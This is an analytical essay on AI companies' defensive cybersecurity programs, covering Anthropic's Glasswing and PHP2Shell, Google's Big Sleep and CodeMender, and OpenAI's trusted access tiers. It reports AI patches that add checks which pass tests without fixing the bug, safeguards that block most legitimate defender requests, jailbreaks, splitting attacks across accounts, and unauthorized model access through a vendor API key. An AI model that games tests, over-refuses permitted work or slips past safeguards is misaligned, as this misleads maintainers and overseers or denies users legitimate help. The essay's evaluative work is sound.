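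The available alternatives also improved during the program. Anthropic says that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. In June, VulnCheck expected other researchers with AI tools to discover many of the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were still pending. Stenberg thinks others would probably have found the problems in curl too, because many people now have capable models and the software to run them on code. If he is right, OSS Scanner's benefit to curl depends on how much sooner it reported those 41 problems than someone else would have.

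## Checking whether defenders got ahead of attackers

Finding a flaw early only helps if attackers would otherwise have found it before users were protected. Anthropic based Project Glasswing on the argument that defenders would use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar, and that many of the flaws would already be patched on users' machines by the time attackers got such a model.

It also matters whether defenders can ever run out of flaws to fix. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, described two possibilities. The optimistic one is that AI is just one step past human ability, so there is a huge but finite number of flaws to find and fix. The pessimistic one is that every new model will reveal kinds of flaws that nobody had imagined. A single head start can give defenders a lasting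 advantage if the first is right, but if the second is right, they need another head start with each more capable model.

### The 63 days before general release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public 63 days after it announced Glasswing. Some defenders had much less time than that.

| Who got Mythos Preview | Date in 2026 | Days before Fable 5's release on June 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff | February 24 | 105 |
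| The first partners | April 7 | 63 |
| About 150 more organizations | June 2 at the earliest | 7 at most |

The third group included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, so many probably had no lead over the public.

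Open-source maintainers could meet the usual 90-day disclosure deadline and still publish their patch weeks after the public got a model of the same class. For a flaw Anthropic reported on April 7, that deadline was July 6, 27 days after Fable 5 came out. By May 22, maintainers had patched only 75 of about 530 severe flaws that Anthropic had reported.

Partners that fixed their own systems didn't depend on the disclosure period, but partners that sell software still had to wait for customers to install the patch.

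### What the safeguards change

June 9 didn't necessarily end the defenders' head start, because Fable 5's safeguards block high-risk cybersecurity work. The head start ends when attackers get around those safeguards, gain access to an unrestricted version, or obtain a similar model from someone else. The dates would count heavily against Anthropic if Fable 5 had given attackers the same help that Glasswing partners got.

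The case for the June release therefore depends on the safeguards. On May 22, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. On June 2, it said it had "yet to develop" them. Fable 5 came out a week later. Anthropic may have been close to finishing the safeguards when it wrote the June post, but it didn't specify in either post what test they had to pass. Readers can't tell from the posts whether the safeguards had met Anthropic's original standard or Anthropic had relaxed it.

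The early results were good. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. All the cases involved the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos.

However, the public could use Fable 5 for only about nine of those 39 weeks, and Anthropic can't report misuse it failed to notice. Its own searches may also miss some weaknesses. thezvi noticed in the August Risk Report's section on biology safeguards that the UK AI Security Institute was much better than Anthropic's other methods at finding new jailbreaks, or ways around the safeguards. The cyber safeguards may have similar gaps.

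### Who decided on access, and why

Defensive benefit was a major reason for Glasswing, but later decisions about access often had other reasons:

- June 9: Anthropic released Fable 5 to all users and limited Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). It cited Glasswing's help for defenders in the launch post.
- June 12: The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic shut the models off for every customer to make sure it complied, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. The government cited national security, and the order cut off defenders along with everyone else.
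- July 1: Both models came back, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). It is unclear whether the needs of defenders influenced this decision.
- Summer: OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, according to the same article. OpenAI made its own defensive argument in August, when it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber.
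- November: Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, again keeping a separate model for vetted users, largely for defensive reasons.
- November 30: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The stated reason was the risk of misuse, not a benefit to defenders.

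Because of the June order, Fable 5 was offline for most of the 27 days between its release and July 6, so maintainers regained much of the head start they had lost to the early release. Neither Anthropic nor the government had planned this, so it is weak evidence that either one judged the timing well.

The good results from the summer are also limited evidence about later models, because safeguards that worked for Fable 5 may be too weak for its successors. Given the November pause, Anthropic evidently thought its filters needed to improve before the next release.

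### Flaws that defenders know about but haven't fixed

A defensive program can also cause harm because it creates a growing list of known but unrepaired flaws. By November, that list included about 4,460 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

Reporting a flaw doesn't make software weaker, because the flaw was already there. But a stolen or leaked list of reported flaws would save attackers the work of searching. Platformer quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper as saying that a private company now had powerful exploits for almost every well-known software project. Anthropic acknowledged in May that the period when people discover flaws quickly but patch them slowly "presents new risks".

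### The PHP leak

Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, show both the value of a defensive program and how it can go wrong. Under certain conditions, the flaws, which security researchers named PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

PHP's developers saw the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, while fixing another problem that an outside audit had found. They suspected an attacker might be able to exploit it but knew of no way to do so. They also couldn't agree on a fix, because every option risked breaking other software or creating new ways to crash servers. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure".

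AI made the flaw's danger clear. The Foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but the flaw became its top priority only in August, after the Foundation joined Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models. The security firm Calif began its audit on July 30 and on August 11 reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz reported it on August 24.

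The repair took 71 days. It changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code, according to Pearlman (2026), in *PHP2Shell*. The developers planned to release it on October 22, and the secret held until two days before:

1. On October 20, the catalog numbers of the two flaws began to circulate online, along with a rumor that they had the maximum severity score of 10. The real score was 9.2.
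2. Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit at work. It deleted the video, but copies spread and helped other people who were trying to build an exploit.
3. Early on October 21, the software supplier Chainguard gave its customers the fix before the agreed time. Attackers could now study the fix while most users had nothing to install.
4. The PHP project released the patches later that day, one day ahead of schedule.

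Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of exploits justified the early release. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) disputed those reports and argued that Chainguard made the wrong decision.

There is some evidence that attackers knew about the flaws before the patches were released. Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17. These attempts may not have succeeded, though. The Foundation examined several supposed exploits that circulated on October 20 and found none that worked, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

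*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. As far as anyone knows, this was true in August, but the claim leaves out the developers who had noticed the underlying problem two years earlier. AI added proof that the problem was dangerous, which got it repaired in ten weeks after the earlier work had repeatedly stalled. This is good evidence for giving vetted researchers access to strong models, but it doesn't support general release, because Calif did its work through a restricted program.

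The leak came from the defenders' side. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes the process as in some ways a model of cooperation that broke down at the last moment. Sharing a patch early with suppliers lets them protect their customers on release day, but every company that receives it is another that could leak it.

### Whether the PHP alarm was justified

On release day, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution. Many other servers will remain unprotected. Greig cites a scan that found PHP on 5.1 million internet addresses, of which at least 758,000 ran versions too old to receive the patch. Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of all vulnerable systems might never be patched.

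Attackers began probing servers on a large scale soon after the release, according to Arghire. But by October 26, the only confirmed successful attacks were on decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asked in December whether this had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The lack of mass attacks fits both answers, because the flaws may have been hard to exploit or the quick response may have worked. Servers that never get the patch offer a rough test. If attackers leave them alone for months, the danger was probably smaller than it seemed. If attackers break into many unpatched servers but few patched ones, the disruption was probably worth it.

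### Patches installed in a hurry

In May, Anthropic advised organizations to spend less time testing and installing patches. This makes sense if attackers can build an exploit within hours, but less testing lets through more faulty patches, which can break the systems they are meant to protect.

On November 17, an internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified information went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed patching after the PHP alert, which he said had caused some systems to "not come back up". The NSA said only that the outage happened during "scheduled routine maintenance", according to the Associated Press story *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Both explanations could be true, since agencies often install patches during planned maintenance, but the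 NSA didn't confirm the link to PHP in that statement.

The evidence is weaker for the other outages that month. McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, repeats a report, based on three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that attempts to fix gaps found by AI had caused the outages. Publicly, JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer. The Trump administration said there was no sign that the outages were connected.

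A named official attributes one outage to patches for flaws that AI helped to find. It would be wrong to blame AI-assisted defense for the whole series, but pressure to fix flaws quickly can make downtime more likely, as former security officials warned after the outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

A developer that counts prevented attacks as a benefit should count this downtime as a harm. A day without computer systems harms a hospital whether an attacker or a faulty patch caused it.

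### Access that reached the wrong people

Restricted access gives defenders a head start only if the restrictions work. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose staff rate or write examples for training AI, had used Mythos Preview without permission. They exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that gives software access to a model, and used it for purposes outside their assigned work.

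The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this in April from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks. The company then checked the logs and rated the risk as low. thezvi agreed that use for biological weapons was unlikely, but he was more worried that someone might have used the model's answers to train a copycat model.

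That month, SiliconANGLE (2026) also reported that a small group from a private online forum had gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on the day of the Glasswing announcement and had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through a vendor's systems. This may be the same incident, since both accounts involve vendors and date from April.

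If the forum report is right, people Anthropic hadn't vetted got access to the model as soon as the partners did. They apparently did little harm. But if a criminal group had gotten the same access, defenders would have had no head start. The simulation by Landolt and colleagues didn't include this case.

The incident is mixed evidence for closed deployment. Anthropic could review the logs and close the route, but it depended on an outsider to discover the problem. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic's February Risk Report hadn't considered the platforms that collect human feedback as a source of risk.

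### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic mainly responds to worries about these programs by forecasting that rivals will soon catch up. On June 2, it said that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards. In April, Stamos had forecast that openly available models would catch up with the leading ones at finding bugs in about six months, or by early October.

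OpenAI seems to have caught up quickly with Anthropic in at least some respects. Pearlman reports that Calif's researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to find the PHP attack, which they reported 126 days after Glasswing began. The PHP Foundation had already scanned the affected software with Mythos. This suggests that Anthropic no longer had an ability that its rivals lacked. One flaw doesn't prove that the models were equally capable, though, because the result also depends on the researchers' skill and on how much time and computing power they used.

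A rival's success doesn't mean attackers had the same ability, since OpenAI and Google also restricted access. Open models would be a bigger problem. Stamos warned that criminals could use them to find and exploit bugs without leaving traces for law enforcement. That would make it hard to tell from known attacks whether his six-month forecast came true.

Attackers showed signs of improving too. Google reported in November that hackers were using AI agents to reverse-engineer patches and exploit the flaws those patches revealed, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues. McAfee quotes the journalist Nicole Perlroth, who said the average time to exploit a flaw had fallen to minus seven days, which would mean attacks typically start a week before the patch. That average can only include flaws that someone exploited, so it doesn't show that attackers are ahead on most flaws. It also doesn't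 show how many of the attackers used AI.

If rivals are only months behind, that is a strong reason to report flaws promptly, because they won't stay hidden for long. It is also a reason to give more defenders access early, but Anthropic invited most Glasswing organizations only a week before general release. Rivals' progress still doesn't excuse avoidable mistakes, because Anthropic can control its vendors' access and security firms can keep their exploit videos private, whatever other companies release.

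Developers could measure the head start more directly. Once a flaw is patched and public, they could give each new open model the old version of the software and record when one first finds the flaw on its own. The head start would be the time from when most users had installed the patch to that date. A negative number would mean that attackers could have found the flaw while most users were still exposed. Testers would have to use models trained before the flaw became public, or hide clues that let a model recognize it.

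## Judging Google's Big Sleep and CodeMender as evidence

Google's AI agents were finding software flaws almost two years before the company introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for vetted defenders. Google DeepMind built the first agent, Big Sleep, with Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero. Big Sleep found its first real flaw in October 2024, and CodeMender, which repairs code, followed a year later. Some of the agents' work is in public code and vulnerability records, so outsiders can check it without relying on Google's account.

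### How Big Sleep finds a flaw

Attackers often exploit flaws that resemble ones maintainers have already fixed. Google's researchers therefore gave Big Sleep a past code change as a starting point, which suits a language model better than an open-ended search. Google Project Zero (2024) described how the agent searched SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine:

1. Researchers collected recent changes to SQLite's code and discarded the trivial ones.
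2. They gave the agent a change, with the programmer's description of it, and asked for related problems in the current code.
3. The agent read the code and proposed something that might go wrong.
4. It wrote a test input and ran SQLite in a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing at each step.
5. If the test didn't work, the agent changed the input and tried again.
6. Once SQLite crashed, the agent traced the cause and wrote a report.

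The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro. SQLite uses the number −1 to mark a row's ID, but one function treated −1 as an ordinary column position. A one-line query could make that function write to the wrong place in memory, which an attacker could probably have exploited.

SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day Google reported it, before it appeared in an official release, so people running release versions were never exposed to it. The post includes the query and identifies the code change that the agent started from, so anyone can reproduce the crash on the old code.

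The evidence that defenders needed Big Sleep to find the flaw is weaker. The researchers ran a fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time without finding the flaw, but they gave two reasons why fuzzing had missed it. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, tested SQLite without the extension that contained the flaw, and the fuzzer they tried works poorly on database queries. They concluded that a fuzzer designed for a particular program would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. Another team's AI system had found a less serious SQLite flaw earlier that year, which is why Google chose SQLite for its test.

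### The exploit Google says it headed off

Google made a much bigger claim on July 15, 2025. *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) said that Big Sleep had discovered another SQLite flaw, which was "known only to threat actors", and that Google had predicted someone was about to use it and was able to "cut it off beforehand". A prevented attack would be among the best evidence any developer has offered.

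In The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, a Google spokesperson said the company's threat intelligence group had seen signs that hackers were preparing to exploit an unknown flaw but couldn't tell which one. The spokesperson said the group passed its clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to identify the flaw. Google wouldn't name the hackers or describe the clues.

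Public records confirm part of the story:

- June 28, 2025: SQLite released version 3.50.2, which included the fix.
- July 1: Google reserved the catalog number CVE-2025-6965.
- July 15: Google published the vulnerability record on the same day as Walker's post.
- By September 5: Google had released its own report on the flaw, according to Coopersmith (2025), in *SQLite*, a message to a security mailing list.

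The flaw was real, and SQLite fixed it before Google announced anything. But the records describe a less severe flaw than Walker did, and a smaller part for Big Sleep in finding it. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-6965 (GCVE-0-2025-6965)* (2025), a copy of the official record, credits the discovery to a researcher in Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from" Big Sleep. Walker called the flaw critical, but OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) gives it a severity score of 7.2, which counts as high, while critical scores start at 9. SQLite's own description, which Coopersmith quotes, is milder still: an attacker who can already insert database commands into an application might make it read past the end of an array.

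The records don't show whether anyone was about to attack. OpenCVE's history listed no known exploitation on July 15, which is consistent with Google's claim that it acted in time, but also with nobody having planned an attack. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google refused to provide technical details and that the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities included no SQLite flaws, though that list is incomplete.

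Releasing the fix didn't protect everyone at once, either. Many programs contain their own copy of SQLite, and each supplier has to send users an updated version. When Walker wrote that Google had cut off the attack, he didn't say whether the hackers' intended targets had updated their software.

There is therefore good public evidence that the flaw existed and was fixed, but that an attack was prevented is still only Google's assertion. Google may have had good reason to protect its intelligence sources in 2025. It could still let an independent investigator examine the clues and publish a conclusion without revealing the clues themselves.

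Even if Google's account is right, human analysts had already narrowed the search before Big Sleep found the flaw. The episode supports using an AI agent together with threat intelligence that most people with access to a Gemini model don't have. Nobody outside Google knows whether researchers would have found the flaw from the same clues without Big Sleep.

For later findings, Walker pointed readers to a public tracker of flaws that Big Sleep has found and Google has disclosed. Outsiders can use it to follow individual findings to their fixes, but a list of disclosed flaws doesn't provide a success rate.

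### How CodeMender repairs code

CodeMender takes on the repair work that overloaded maintainers struggle to do. In their October 2025 post, Popa and Flynn described a process that goes roughly like this:

1. The agent uses a debugger and code search to trace a problem to its root cause.
2. It writes a patch.
3. It tests the patch with program analysis. Some tools examine the code without running it, some watch it run, and others compare its behavior before and after the change.
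4. A language model acting as a judge compares the old and new code and checks that the program still does what it should. If it finds a mistake, CodeMender revises the patch.
5. A human researcher reviews any patch that passes before Google submits it.
6. The project's maintainers decide whether to accept it.

Finding the root cause matters because a program can crash far from the original mistake. In one of Google's examples, the crash report described data overflowing a block of memory, but the real error was in how the program kept track of nested elements in an XML file. A patch that only checked the size of the block could have stopped that crash without fixing the error.

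CodeMender can also rewrite code that has no known flaw. Google used it on parts of libwebp, an image library, to add annotations that tell the compiler to add checks on the limits of memory blocks. In 2023, attackers had used an overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones without the owners clicking on anything. Popa and Flynn wrote that the annotations would have made that flaw, and most other overflows in the annotated code, impossible to exploit. This kind of work is especially valuable if every new model reveals flaws nobody had imagined, because it protects against whole classes of mistakes without anyone having to find each one. But it only helps users whose copy of the library was built with those checks.

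### What the 72 fixes can show

By October 6, 2025, after six months of work on CodeMender, open-source projects had merged 72 of its security fixes into their official code, including some projects with as many as 4.5 million lines. Merged fixes are strong evidence in principle, but Google didn't link to these 72, so outsiders would first have to find them.

Twelve fixes a month is also a small number, and Popa and Flynn did not give the success rate. They said that maintainers had accepted "many" of the patches Google submitted, but not how many it submitted. Maintainers accepted 90% of the patches if Google submitted 80, but only 10% if it submitted 720. In the second case, they may have spent more time on the rejected patches than the accepted ones saved.

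Even the acceptance rate would make CodeMender look better than it is, because Google's researchers remove bad patches first. Suppose the agent produces 1,000 patches, the researchers pass 100 and maintainers merge 90. The acceptance rate would be 90%, although only 9% of the agent's patches were merged. To judge the agent alone, readers would also need to know how many patches Google's researchers rejected.

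Research on other AI systems is a reason to want those numbers. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two models from OpenAI and Anthropic patch six serious vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known exploit and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. The models often fixed only some of the affected code or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause.

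The researchers deliberately chose complex flaws and didn't test CodeMender, which has more tools for catching such errors, so their result is not an estimate of CodeMender's success rate.

A better test of CodeMender would use a fixed set of flaws. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes such a test at Georgia Tech, where researchers gave ten combinations of model and agent software the same 63 real crashes to repair. Google could run CodeMender on those crashes and publish every result, including the failures.

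### Automatic patches in OSS-Fuzz

On July 29, 2026, Google added CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, which had found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016 but left maintainers to fix them. FFmpeg maintainers had criticized Google for reporting valid bugs without supplying patches. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that OSS-Fuzz now passes the details of a crash to CodeMender, which looks for the cause and writes a patch. If a patch is available, Google attaches it to its report.

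The first version covers only memory flaws in C and C++ programs. Google tests each patch in an isolated environment to check that the program compiles, no longer crashes on the same input and still passes its other tests. Google's engineers also review the patches during the trial period. Google withholds patches from projects that ban AI-written code, and other projects can opt out.

This design is careful because OSS-Fuzz starts with a crash that anyone can reproduce, so maintainers rarely get a false alarm. It also makes the AI's contribution clearer than in most defensive programs, because a conventional fuzzer finds the flaw and CodeMender's benefit is whatever time it saves in getting a good patch released.

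However, the checks have a weak point. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that researchers found AI patches can stop a crash without fixing the underlying bug. Heldt and colleagues found the same problem with other agents. Human review should catch some of these patches, but Google calls that review temporary. If it ends, the acceptance rate from the trial period will no longer be a reliable guide.

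Kilian and Ingram did not say how many patches were accepted or rejected. Six days earlier, TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) had pointed out that Google had not published patch-acceptance rates, false-positive rates or data on whether patches broke anything. Flynn did not provide this data either in September, when he wrote that defenders could generate "in minutes" patches that used to take weeks.

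Under the usual 90-day disclosure convention, the first OSS-Fuzz reports with patches attached should have become public by late October, so outsiders could start to check the results themselves. For each report, a researcher could record whether maintainers merged the patch unchanged, rewrote it or ignored it, and how long the repair took. Comparing those times with repair times for similar flaws before July 29 would give a rough estimate of the benefit.

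Faster patches help only if users also install them sooner. In November 2026, Google reported that an AI framework had turned security patches into exploits without human help (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*).

### How Gemini release documents use the agents

Google first presented CodeMender in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, a post about its security strategy, not in a case for releasing a Gemini model. Walker's similar post on Big Sleep appeared shortly before the summer's main security conferences and also promoted Google's other security tools.

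Google linked CodeMender more closely to a release decision in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* defends a general release and a restricted one differently. For the publicly released 3.6 Flash, the safety section cites stronger safeguards against cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The post mentions a "head start" for defenders only for 3.5 Flash Cyber, which governments and trusted partners would use through CodeMender.

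CodeMender was therefore the channel for restricted access, and its past results weren't the stated reason for general release. Big Sleep's team tested the new model on hard-to-find flaws in software such as Chrome and Safari. The tests gave Google evidence of the model's ability, which matters for assessing both the benefit and the danger.

Google's formal safety documents also focus on risk. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes five steps: identifying risks, assessing them before safeguards are applied, reducing them, assessing the remaining risk and deciding whether to accept it. None of these steps is a separate assessment of benefits.

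Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 as a model for coding, office work and cyber defense (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). It cited one result from Wiz, a security company, which had used Argon to find a critical flaw in hospital software that earlier frontier models had missed. But Zorz reports that Google didn't name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw. Google said it gave vetted defenders access first because a phased approach was necessary for safety.

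Argon became available to everyone on October 13, according to KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), so the first defenders had a lead of about two weeks. They got access through the Fairwind Program, which Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists as a mitigation under "Trusted Access". Big Sleep, CodeMender and defensive benefits don't appear in the headings of the report's chapters on mitigations and misuse. The agents may still come up in the text, but the structure suggests that Google treated restricted access as a way to reduce risk and didn't count repaired software as a reason for general release.

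### Why the agents say little about general release

CodeMender's results come from a model, specialized software and human reviewers working together. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* says the combination finds and fixes vulnerabilities better than a language model alone, so a customer who gets only the model should expect worse results. An attacker doesn't need all the same parts, because an exploit can work without keeping the program running properly or satisfying a maintainer.

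The July 2026 tests help isolate the model's contribution. Popa and Flynn reported that 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 confirmed issues in Chrome's V8 engine in a fixed number of attempts, while the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash found 47 and Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. 3.5 Flash Cyber was the only model to find ten of its 55 issues, and at least one of the other two found each of the remaining 45. By this measure, most of the defensive benefit was already available without the restricted model.

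Google chose the test and didn't report false alarms, and the ten additional issues may have been the most serious. Still, few developers have published a comparison that shows this much about what would have happened without the AI.

The same post also shows a risk of wider access. In a test on Google's own systems, 3.5 Flash Cyber found a flaw in a sensitive service and wrote an exploit that worked every time and got past two standard protections. Google's engineers used this result to secure the service, but someone else with the model could use the same ability to attack a similar one. The 72 accepted fixes don't measure that risk, and neither would any number of OSS-Fuzz patches.

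### Credit for defensive work that justifies no release

Google could have produced most of these fixes without giving anyone outside the company access to a model, so they are weak evidence for release. Google deserves credit for them, though, because maintainers and users get the repaired code without any attacker getting a new tool. In the earlier formula, such work lowers the baseline harm whether or not Google releases its next model.

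Google also pays for work that others would otherwise have to do. OSS-Fuzz is free, and Kilian and Ingram note that most projects couldn't afford to scan their code continuously with frontier models. Google has its own engineers review the patches, so it takes on some of the burden that AI-generated reports have placed on volunteers. If critics valued defensive work only when it justified a release, companies would have less reason to do defensive work that doesn't require a release.

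A defender of general release could reply that customers pay for the models behind these agents, and that any Google Cloud customer can now run CodeMender on publicly available Gemini models. This gives some support to releasing those models, since more organizations can repair their own code. But Google wouldn't have to release its strongest cyber model to everyone. It could offer that model only inside CodeMender, as it planned to do with 3.5 Flash Cyber, and limit customers to finding and fixing flaws in code they control.

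## Judging OpenAI's trusted access for cyber defenders

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, now also called Daybreak access, gives vetted defenders direct access to a model that refuses fewer of their requests, whereas Google planned to keep its restricted cyber model inside CodeMender. OpenAI's hardening argument for the program depends on two claims that both need evidence: that defenders will fix more flaws, and that identity checks and monitoring will keep attackers from getting the same help.

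### Ratings and defensive measures side by side

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) says a "High" model can attack well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or give real help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a "Critical" model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

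| Model | Rating or test result | Defensive measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 27% on hacking exercises | Grants, since 2023 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 76% on hacking exercises | December: plans for trusted access; Aardvark, a flaw-finding agent, in private testing |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High | February 5: Trusted Access for Cyber |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | High | April 14: more access levels and GPT-5.4-Cyber |
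| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | High; finished a 32-step attack simulation in 2 of 10 tries | May 7: GPT-5.5-Cyber; June 22: Patch the Planet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | High; finished the same simulation in 7 of 10 tries | August 10: GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical | September 3: $1 billion pledged for defenders of essential services |
| GPT-6.2 models, late 2026 | No test results in the GPT-6.2 Cyber announcement | November 5: GPT-6 Cyber; December 2: GPT-6.2 Cyber |

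GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, seems to have been the first that OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) calls GPT-5.4 the first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level and says these safeguards build on those for GPT-5.3-Codex. By July the rating no longer separated strong models from weak ones, since the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies it to all three models in the family, including the cheapest.

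The scores in the table don't form a single trend, because OpenAI changed tests when they became too easy for newer models. Astra got full marks on one benchmark of known browser flaws, but OpenAI suspects that some of them were in its training data. A test built from privately written programs is better evidence. Astra solved 99.2% of that test's reverse-engineering challenges when given four tries at each, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

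OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the defensive reasoning that came with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI argued that the model could help find and fix flaws much faster, and that other companies' cyber-capable models, some with open weights, would soon be widely available. It also pointed out that a request to find vulnerabilities in some code could come from the code's maintainer or from a thief. Safeguards that can't distinguish the two hinder legitimate work. OpenAI did not estimate how much attackers would gain.

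OpenAI's program usually gives defenders little or no head start. GPT-5.5 came out two weeks before GPT-5.5-Cyber, and the GPT-5.6 system card appeared a month before GPT-5.6-Cyber. Defenders mainly get fewer refusals. OpenAI wrote in May that it hadn't designed GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so an attacker who got around the ordinary model's safeguards would have nearly the same tool. As with Anthropic's Fable 5, the case for release depends on how well those safeguards work.

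### How a defender gets access

OpenAI's access rules from late November 2026 describe a process with several checks:

1. Applicants identify themselves. Individuals must be at least 18, and companies and governments apply separately.
2. OpenAI reviews the applicant's identity, intended use and risk. It also considers the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".
3. Approved companies choose which employees or projects can use the access.
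4. Users switch it on for a particular request. The default is off.

OpenAI also tightened account security over the summer, and since September 1 it has required individual members to use hardware security keys, physical devices that protect an account even if someone steals its password. Members may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They can't resell the access or build it into a product for customers.

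OpenAI then monitors use. For Astra, a fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model reads them and blocks answers that break the rules. Accounts that cross a risk threshold get a closer automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can restrict, suspend or ban these accounts.

Attackers can split an operation into harmless-looking steps and spread them over several accounts, and OpenAI lists this among the threats it plans for. Monitoring also depends on what OpenAI can see, and some business customers have an arrangement under which it doesn't keep their data. In April, OpenAI warned that its more permissive models might come with limits on such arrangements. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, states that the identity and use-case checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

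### What each level unlocks

Since August, the program has had two levels. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general models for work such as code review, malware analysis and testing patches. Daybreak Red adds the specialized cyber models, for customers who simulate attacks or research exploits. OpenAI measured how much Blue changes for two general models:

| Share of requests completed | Standard safeguards | Daybreak Blue |
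|---|---|---|
| Writing a test exploit, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% |
| Writing a test exploit, GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack, GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% |
| Simulating an attack, GPT-6 Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% |

These results confirm the defenders' complaint that ordinary safeguards block work they need to do. They also show how much depends on the identity check, since anyone who passes it dishonestly gets the higher rate.

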